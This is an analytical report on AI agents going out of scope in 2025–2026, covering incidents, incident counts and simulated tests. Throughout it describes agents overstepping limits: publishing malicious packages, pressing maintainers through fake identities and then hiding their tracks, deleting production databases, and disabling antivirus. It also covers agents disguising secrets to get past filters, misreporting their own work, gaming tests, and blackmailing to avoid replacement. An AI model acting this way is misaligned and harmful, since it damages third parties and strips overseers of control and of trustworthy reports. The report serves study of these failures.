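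Claude Mythos 5's actions are harder to excuse. The fictional company's setup notes included an instruction to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing there for real would be wrong. Then it decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. The package it published was online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new software for malware.

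To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, researchers showed separate copies of it the same computer outputs one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas during the run the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the point at which the agent was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of those replays.

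Anthropic changed its explanation after these experiments. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The later account is better supported, because it rests on comparisons of what the models did under different conditions. It still has weaknesses, because the replays start partway through transcripts that already contain misconduct, which may encourage more of it, and because AI models did most of the grading.

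Google's Gemini apparently behaved better. According to Bouke, it carried out three intrusions but stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke found no statement about whether Meta's Muse Spark stopped.

### Agents that saw a limit and crossed it

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes this difference from the Irregular tests. AISI's agents were not misled by any false statement about the network. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction.

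In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, add that the project's name resembled the simulated target's, and that the agent inferred it could reach the target through the project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

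The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

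Agents overstepped in 10 of the 122 runs, but the results differed widely between models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). Neither percentage is a reliable rate, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and one agent took most of the actions in a single long effort.

AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent that believed it was in an exercise might also cover its tracks. But this agent hid its actions after a real person objected, which is difficult to explain as an honest error. Outside the Hugging Face intrusion, this is the clearest case of an agent meeting a limit and working around it. Lu and Bengio read the reasoning in many of the summer's incidents as showing that the agents sensed they were doing wrong and then rationalised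 it. That reading fits Mythos 5 well but not Opus 4.7, which questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of the replays.

There is too little information about the remaining cases to sort them this way. In the Australian case, Bouke treats the target as a government statistics portal, while the press referred to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Bouke cites a news report, published the day after the disclosure, about growing doubts that an agent had hacked the Medicare portal. Higgins does not say what the OpenAI agents in the US government databases were asked to do, or whether they recognised a limit.

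The mining agent differs in another way from the agents in the Anthropic and AISI cases, which went out of scope to pursue their assigned tasks. Mining cryptocurrency has no obvious use in a training task. Edwards reports that the developers have since tightened their safeguards.

### Impossible tasks and the chance to stop

Several of these agents overstepped after their task became, or seemed to become, impossible. Bouke audited publicly documented incidents to find out how general that pattern is. The audit covers incidents from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which an agent with tools caused, or tried to cause, an effect outside its authorised scope. It includes only cases where a developer, evaluator or public authority had published its own report. Bouke stopped searching when two rounds in a row found nothing new.

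This produced 22 cases. Twelve came from evaluations, six from internal tests and three from training. Only one, the deletion of a company's production database in July 2025, came from deployment. In 19 of the 22, an environment that should have been isolated had an open route to the internet.

In six of the 22 cases, the agent could not complete its task within its scope. In three it could have, in nine the reports do not include this information, and the other four did not fit any of these categories. The figure of six is uncertain. A second reader who independently classified the same reports agreed with the first on feasibility only 55% of the time, mostly because one of them inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". Bouke also counts the AISI case among the six. According to AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no legitimate solution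 existed, but in other runs agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed, so evidently agents can overstep even when the task is possible.

In the Hugging Face case, agents used their message board mostly to discuss tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Bouke calculates that such a task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is the best number on the subject, but it measures discussion, not break-ins. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, and an agent stuck on a task also has more time to discover a message board.

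Bouke offers a simple model of why impossibility should matter. Each attempt an agent makes can end the run in one of three ways: it completes the task legitimately (with probability *s*), it stops safely (*g*) or it produces an out-of-scope effect (*e*). Otherwise it tries again, until its budget of *K* attempts runs out. If these probabilities stay constant and *h* is their sum, the chance that the run ends out of scope is

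(*e* / *h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 10% chance of success (*s*), a 1% chance that the agent gives up (*g*) and a 1% chance that it goes out of scope (*e*). With a budget of 100 attempts, about 8% of runs end out of scope. If the task is impossible, *s* falls to zero and the figure rises to 43%. If the agent also cannot give up, it reaches 63%. The chance of going out of scope on any single attempt is 1% in all three cases, and the total rises because runs have fewer other ways to end.

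Real agents do not have constant probabilities. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope into replays of the Mythos 5 run, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns had followed. Still, some direct evidence supports the constant-probability model's main implication, that a usable way to stop reduces the risk. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Bouke cites a similar result from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one version, and on 9% when it could flag a task for a person to look at.

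By contrast, the early Opus 4.6 was inclined to stop but had no working way to do so. An observer who saw only the result would have concluded that it had refused to quit.

Training also affects the inclination. Anthropic built deliberately impossible practice tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, which employees found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now says that leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The commercial pressure behind that choice will recur, because customers also dislike agents that give up easily.

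Bouke's model further splits *e* into how often an agent tries something out of scope and how often the environment lets the attempt succeed. The incident record mostly provides evidence about the environment, because it documents many open routes to the internet. It cannot show how often agents try, because companies report attempts that worked and seldom count those that a barrier blocked. Twenty of Bouke's 22 incidents had an effect outside the permitted scope, but for the same reason this is not a success rate.

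### How voluntary disclosure shapes the record

Seventeen of the 22 incidents became public between July and September 2026. Agents may have become more capable of causing them by then, but companies had also started looking for them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. That search missed the January case, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. A company with no incidents to report may never have searched for them.

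A company that knows of an incident may keep it to itself. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had been writing to DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, SiliconANGLE reports, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The news site CTech also quotes the company as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, the decision to disclose was left to OpenAI. The researchers succeeded because a wiki keeps a public history, and outsiders would probably never have known if the agents had used a private server.

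Delays in detection and disclosure also mean that any count for recent months is likely to be too low. OpenAI detected the Australian incident 54 days after it happened and disclosed it 44 days after that. Another case on Bouke's list, in which an agent uploaded files to the web so it could cite them, happened in October 2025 and became public eleven months later.

Companies' first accounts of incidents also tend to favour the company. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed a configuration error, but after a deeper investigation it attributed more of the problem to the model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR on broader terms than OpenAI accepted, including access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

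These gaps mean that the true number of incidents is higher than the published one, by an unknown amount. The published incidents also over-represent AI companies, which keep full transcripts of their tests and have researchers who read them, while an ordinary business may have neither. Bouke's list is skewed further towards AI companies because it requires an official report. It has no entry for the mining agent or the US government databases. It also omits the Australian case recounted by Lu and Bengio, in which a personal agent cancelled a stranger's fitness-class booking to move its user up a waiting list. That happened in everyday use, not in a hacking test, and the public learned of it from the press.

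## Agents at work: individual incidents and incident counts

Most people who use AI agents give them ordinary jobs, such as fixing a bug, clearing out a folder or booking a class. The model's usual safeguards are on, and nobody has asked it to hack anything. But the agent often has real credentials and works directly on production systems, so its mistakes take effect immediately.

The evidence about these cases is thinner than for the summer's intrusions. It usually starts with a user's complaint or a news story, and only occasionally with a log. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects hundreds of cases from two public databases, including three in which an agent deleted part of a company's live system.

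### Three deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted a company's production database. The company's founder, who was using the agent, had ordered a freeze on code changes and all other actions. The agent ran destructive commands on the live system anyway, and the founder learned of the deletion only afterward.

The freeze failed because it was an instruction to the model, which still had access to the database. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that Replit had to update its agent after the case drew wide attention on X.

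In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. Production changes at AWS normally need two people's approval, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that rule. It deleted the environment to rebuild it, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues write that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that the full details are not public.

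The clearest corporate case of 2026 happened at the company PocketOS, because the account identifies the credential that made the damage possible. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It used a credential for Railway, a hosting service, that somebody had issued for managing web domains but that could also delete production data. The agent deleted the production database and the backups of its storage volumes in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene.

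Afterwards, the Replit agent wrote that it had deleted the database without permission. The PocketOS agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Such confessions are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a model explaining a disaster produces a plausible account and may cite a rule that played no part in its reasoning at the time. Anthropic relied too much on such statements in its first account of the summer's intrusions. Without the reasoning from before the deletion, nobody can tell whether the PocketOS agent misread its situation or ignored a limit it had recognised. The Replit agent's deletion was out of scope whatever its reasoning, because the freeze prohibited it.

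### Harm to people who never used the agent

The Australian fitness-class case did much less damage, but it affected a person who had nothing to do with the agent. Wang and colleagues, who appear to describe the same case, write that an agent exploring a gym's booking interface removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The gym's own access controls probably failed, since its server evidently let one customer's agent remove another customer.

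If the agent was trying to move its user up the list, as Lu and Bengio report, the removal was a forbidden way to reach that goal. In Wang and colleagues' account, it could have been a careless experiment. An agent log from before the removal would probably settle the question, but neither account quotes one.

The case of the software maintainer has better evidence. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then researched the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, and published a post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

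The agent's post was public, and Shambaugh published his own account. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that these were not explicitly designed to trigger such behaviour. They conclude that the agent was pressuring the maintainer to accept its code, and that malicious prompting did not explain its behaviour. The main weakness in this evidence is that the instructions came from the owner, who had an interest in showing that nobody had ordered the attack.

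No technical boundary failed in this case, because the agent could search the web and publish a post without a stolen credential or a software flaw. Attacking a volunteer's reputation was outside its task of contributing code, but a system that checks only credentials would not have blocked the attack.

### Twelve minutes in a university laboratory

The most detailed record of a deployed agent acting outside its scope comes from a university laboratory. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from system logs, command history and messages between agents. The laboratory used six agents for its daily work. The primary agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could install software and execute commands on the machine. An oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the primary agent's work.

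Six hours before the incident, the laboratory's principal investigator asked both agents to evaluate a tool for software developers. The primary agent recommended installing it immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security and that there was no clear need for it. The investigator agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the primary agent to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the message.

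Later the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread was written for human developers, and neither the thread nor the investigator's message contained an instruction to install anything. When the investigator asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The investigator replied "continué", which they normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would proceed with the investigator's approval and started the installation in the same turn, without waiting for an answer.

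When the installer paused for confirmation, the agent ran it again with a setting that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 "skills" (add-ons for the agent) and overwrote the registry that listed the 17 it already had. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine. It tried to set up a login for the tool, but this failed. It then tried a command that needed administrator rights, but the machine's permissions blocked it. The investigator noticed twelve minutes after the exchange began and told the agent to stop, which it did.

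The oversight agent found the machine-wide package about 18 hours later, during a routine review, and removed it. It missed the damaged registry and the 107 unwanted skills, which a forensic review found days after the incident. The agent had no access to email, calendars or cloud services, but Cuadros and Maiga think continued escalation would probably have given it the credentials for these.

Cuadros and Maiga propose the term "ambient persuasion" for cases where ordinary content, not written to manipulate an agent, precedes an unauthorised action. This differs from prompt injection, which requires an attacker. They identify six features of the thread that might make action more likely, including appeals to authority and an emphasis on easy installation. They coded these features after the incident and do not claim that any of them caused the behaviour.

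The evidence that the thread caused the incident is weak. The agent had already wanted to install the tool six hours earlier. Its standing instructions also conflicted, since one was to ask when uncertain and another was to be resourceful before asking, and no rule covered software installation. One point in favor of the thread as the cause is that the agent had worked for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident in the logs, but the tool was also new that day. Replaying the conversation many times with and without the thread, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, could help separate these explanations.

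The logs give stronger support for two other findings: the agent acted against a refusal it had acknowledged, and it responded to failures by trying more powerful commands instead of checking whether it had permission. The system treated the refusal as just another message, so nothing prevented the installation once the agent had decided on it.

### Counts from news stories and users' posts

These cases show how an agent at work can go wrong. Several groups have also tried to count such incidents, and their totals depend heavily on where they looked and what they included.

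Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 entries in the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, two collections of publicly reported cases that link to media coverage. They searched for entries about agents, removed duplicates and checked the remaining 950 against the linked reports. They kept 695 incidents and excluded the other 255 because the subject was not an agent, no failure or harm had occurred, or the problem did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

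Wang and colleagues sorted the 695 incidents into 12 types of failure. An incident can belong to more than one type, so the totals for the 12 types add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly, so many of these incidents involve no rogue agent in the sense used here. In 453 of them, the user took part in every step, as when ChatGPT invented newspaper articles. A system took the lead in the other 242, but these include a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot and an incident, recorded in 2018, in which a telecommunications company's bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake. The category closest to out-of-scope action is boundary violation, in which the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. It contains 261 incidents, 91 of them with a system in the lead. Some are minor, such as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator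 agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

The number is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 entries that their search had passed over and found that 23 met the criteria. If the sample is representative, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in those two databases alone. The date of an entry may also differ from the date of the incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 entries added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026 and noted that not all of them describe events from those months.

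Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, with funding from AISI, searched users' posts on X for incidents of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intended. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction without hiding it. They collected about 3.4 million posts, published between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more.

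To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. The model can therefore apply the rubric about as well as a person, but neither can tell from a screenshot alone whether it is genuine or what happened before it. The researchers looked into the background of only some cases.

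Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about 74%) received a 5, the lowest score that counted. A 5 requires clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that seems more likely than an innocent one, but the evidence can be partial, the behaviour minor or the credibility in some doubt. Only the matplotlib case received an 8, and none received a 9. Most harms were limited or easy to reverse. For the more serious ones, such as deleted databases, Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that a misunderstood instruction may be a better explanation than scheming. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that they found 698 cases of scheming.

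Adding the 695 and the 698 together would count some events twice, because the two collections overlap. Both include the matplotlib post, the Kiro outage and the case of Google's Antigravity agent, which deleted a user's entire drive when asked to clear a cache. A study can also be recorded as an incident. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes press coverage of a study, quite possibly Shaffer Shane and colleagues' own.

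### METR's 44 incidents and the industry surveys

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. But only two of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* came from the companies in confidence. Another 18 came from METR's own tests of the models' abilities, and 24 came from public documents.

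METR included only cases in which the agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and left out tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The 44 cases are still a selection, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Since those 18 came from tests, at most 26 of the 44 involve agents doing actual work. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use.

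Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' abilities and risks. The other three come from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance is weak evidence of which company's agents behave worse, because a company that published nothing would have no such entries. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

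METR sorted the incidents into tiers of severity and used Claude Opus 4.7 to score them within each tier. Seven of the incidents involve that model. METR does not say on its page whether this affected the scores.

Surveys of companies produce the most alarming figures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, reported in April that 65% of the 418 IT and security professionals it surveyed online in January had experienced at least one "AI agent-related incident" in the previous year. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The company sells software for finding and controlling the accounts and credentials that agents use, so it benefits when customers believe that incidents are common.

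How the survey worded its question matters at least as much as who sponsored it. Neither the press release nor the web page for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), gives the exact question or defines an "AI agent-related incident". Respondents could reasonably have included an attack on an agent, an employee pasting confidential data into one, or an ordinary outage, none of which requires an agent to have gone beyond its scope.

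The harm figures are also ambiguous. The press release reports data exposure at 61%, operational disruption at 43% and financial losses at 35%. It adds that no respondent reported zero business impact, which makes sense only if the question went to those who had already reported an incident. In that case, about 40% of the whole sample reported data exposure and about 23% reported financial losses.

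Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) had published another survey, this one commissioned by Zenity, which sells security and governance software for AI. It found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. The gap between 47% and 65% may come from the narrower phrase "security incident", from different samples or from both. The 53% figure is more relevant to rogue agents, but it could include agents whose permissions someone had set up wrongly.

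### The missing denominator

Wang and colleagues, Shaffer Shane and colleagues, and METR count only the incidents they found. Their counts do not give an incident rate, because that would also require the number of times an incident could have occurred, and none of them knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in a million tasks one year and 500 incidents in ten million tasks the next. Incidents have risen fivefold, but because use has risen tenfold, the risk per task has halved, from 100 incidents per million tasks to 50.

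This matters for the best-known trend in the field. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number they can observe is the product of three things:

observed incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents that reach the count

A rise in any of the three raises the total. The table gives some combinations that would each produce the 4.9-fold increase. The growth figures in the first two columns are invented.

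| Growth in tasks | Growth in share of incidents counted | Implied change in incidents per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as high |
| Twofold | None | About 2.5 times as high |
| Fivefold | None | Almost unchanged |
| Tenfold | None | About half |
| Two and a half times | Twofold | Almost unchanged |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing the increase with other activity on X. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI cannot easily explain the whole increase. But neither comparison measures how much people used agents. Several more capable agent products, including OpenClaw, came out during those months, and their users may have run far more tasks without posting more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changes in reporting and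 a change in the models' behaviour as possible explanations.

The 65% in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey is a percentage of the people who answered the questionnaire. Companies count equally whether they have one agent or 5,000, and whether they had one incident or 50, so a customer cannot use the figure to estimate how likely an agent is to go wrong on a given task.

Even a true incident rate would depend on the unit used, such as tasks or actions. An agent that works through the night may take thousands of actions in a single task, so its rate per task could rise while its rate per action falls. Total harm can also rise while the rate falls. In the example above, each task is half as risky, but five times as many incidents occur.

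AI companies are best placed to supply the missing number because they can count the tasks run on their own services. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after the summer's intrusions, which shows that a search on that scale is possible. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to search training data for similar events and find out how often they happened. The number of incidents and the number of opportunities for them would then come from the same records, at least for training.

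### Patterns that recur across the sources

The databases over-represent cases that interest journalists, X over-represents programmers, and METR's list over-represents a company that publishes a lot about its own models. Cuadros and Maiga describe a single laboratory. A pattern that appears in all of these sources is less likely to result from one source's bias, although the collections overlap, so they are not fully independent.

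Agents that meet an obstacle often look for a way around it. The laboratory agent did this for several steps in a row. In posts on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found an agent restricted to planning that reportedly started a second agent with permission to make changes. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. The agents in these posts were working in ordinary deployments, so the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests.

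Every kind of source also includes cases of agents violating written prohibitions. Besides the Replit freeze and the laboratory's stand-down order, a Gemini coding agent sent code directly to a production repository although its instructions prohibited this without the user's permission. An alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut down the process. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. These cases don't show how often agents obey prohibitions, because users rarely post about agents that follow instructions.

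In several cases, including those at PocketOS and AWS, the agent already had more access than its task required, so it did not need to break in. A user on X reported asking an agent to create a demonstration account with realistic data. The agent used stored credentials to write a paid subscription into the production database, which got it past the free version's limits.

People often discover a failure too late to do anything about it. Wang and colleagues identified 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and in 54 of them the system was taking the lead. They warn against inferring frequency from such counts. Still, it makes sense that the system led in most of these incidents, because an agent that takes many steps between reports can do more before anyone looks.

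An agent's own report of its actions may be wrong. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 twice told a user that it had saved files when it had only kept them in its working memory, and the user lost the data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues classify this as strategic deception, but the model may have lost track of what it had done. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of its 44 incidents. The agent did not take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs in any of the 44. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if somebody had applied it.

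Deletion is the most conspicuous pattern and also the one most likely to reflect bias, because programmers use agents heavily and post about them, and a missing database is hard to overlook. Less obvious errors can spread much further before anyone notices. The coding agent of Lovable, a service for building applications, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

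## Experiments in simulated companies and test networks

Researchers running an experiment know the total number of attempts, which incident counts leave out. They can also change one sentence of an agent's instructions and rerun the test, which they can't do after an agent deletes a real company's database. But they have to invent the setting, and the agent's behaviour may depend on its details.

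Anthropic made this kind of study famous with *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which 16 models from several companies handled email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and acknowledged that the story was contrived. Anthropic says its newer models no longer blackmail the executive in this scenario, but the scenario is now so well known that a good result is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

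### Dull jobs with an obstacle in the way

Later researchers dropped the threat of replacement and gave agents routine office work. Irregular, which also built the tests behind several of the summer's intrusions, set up a real network of servers and applications for a fictional company called MegaCorp. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents doing three jobs there: finding documents in an internal wiki, downloading files to a backup server, and turning technical documents into social media posts. Their instructions did not mention security or hacking.

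Two agents shared the wiki job. One of them, the analyst, was denied access to a restricted document. The lead agent would not accept this and kept demanding that the analyst find another way. The analyst then found a secret key in the wiki's source code and used it to pose as an administrator. On the backup server, antivirus software blocked an agent from downloading malware. The agent found an administrator's password in a script, switched off the antivirus software and downloaded the file. Both controls failed because somebody had left a powerful credential where an agent could read it.

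In the social media task, according to Irregular, a malicious user asked for a post containing a password. The reviewing agent refused at first, but the writing agent persuaded it by claiming that management had approved the post. When a filter on outgoing text blocked the password, the agents disguised it. The episode therefore began as deliberate misuse, although nobody had told the agents to get around the filter. The Irish Examiner's *Exploit every vulnerability*, however, reported that agents had published passwords without being asked to.

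Irregular reports such behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but its summary doesn't give the fraction, the number of runs or the names of the models. Without those figures, the experiment is little stronger as evidence than a collection of anecdotes. The instructions also pushed the agents to keep going, with phrases that told them to analyse any error and find a way to proceed, or that described the task as urgent. Irregular calls this standard practice in agent design and thinks it contributed to the attacks. That is plausible, but measuring the contribution would require running the same jobs with and without those phrases.

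*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, and access to a Discord server and an unrestricted terminal. Each could rewrite its own standing instructions, and some had administrator rights. Twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents, improvising their attacks, so the study has no fixed task or count of runs.

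The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal the Social Security number in an email, but shared the full email, including the number, when asked for it. A different researcher asked an agent to delete a message containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so with her agreement it wiped its own email setup. It then said the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's site.

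In these cases the agents mostly obeyed people who had no authority over them, so the study is better evidence about hijacking than about rogue agents. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, reasoning that one counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability. They also describe attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge emails. The agents showed surprisingly little initiative. Even when told to act autonomously, they usually went back to their owners for detailed instructions, though faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

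The main objection to the study is that its agents had almost no restraints. Limiting which tools an agent can use and checking who is giving it orders would have blocked several of the attacks. The study can't show how many companies take those precautions.

### Astra and the 29.2%

AISI has produced the best-known failure rate in the field. After agents in its live-internet tests targeted a real open-source project, AISI recreated the situation in simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the intended target uses. AISI ran the models without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

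Each agent appeared to have a Linux machine with hacking tools and an internet connection left on by accident. In reality, another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the result of every command, and the agent could not reach any outside system. The agent's task was to retrieve a hidden text from a particular server, and its instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which did not include the internet. Most scenarios opened with notes on earlier attempts, all of which had failed. In one, the notes covered more than 19 hours of work and ended with the conclusion that the only promising route needed a key the agent could not obtain.

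AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times, which implies about 500 runs for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, in none. These rates include attempts that the simulated maintainer did not accept. Agents also created fake identities and misled the maintainers about what the code did. Many runs ended before any such attempt, with the agent stuck at a test meant to keep out bots, so the rates might have been higher with a longer time limit.

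AISI wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the 29.2% applies to an agent with a nearly hopeless task, an apparently open internet connection and no filters. It is not an estimate for hacking tests in general, and still less for office work. However, a few extreme scenarios do not account for the result. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs in the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing. If there were 500 runs in total, it attacked in roughly 27% of the runs in the other 90 scenarios.

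AISI used the simulation to test the effect of a single change to the instructions. The original instructions listed what was in scope but did not explicitly exclude everything else. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten most provocative scenarios, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or about one in 12.

Astra's requests for permission are just as relevant to unattended work. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, but no operator was present. The testing software answered every question with a stock message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. The university laboratory's agent had similarly taken "continué" for consent. Any company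 whose software automatically tells a waiting agent to carry on may be approving requests that nobody has read.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, but they attacked less often than GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra did better than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

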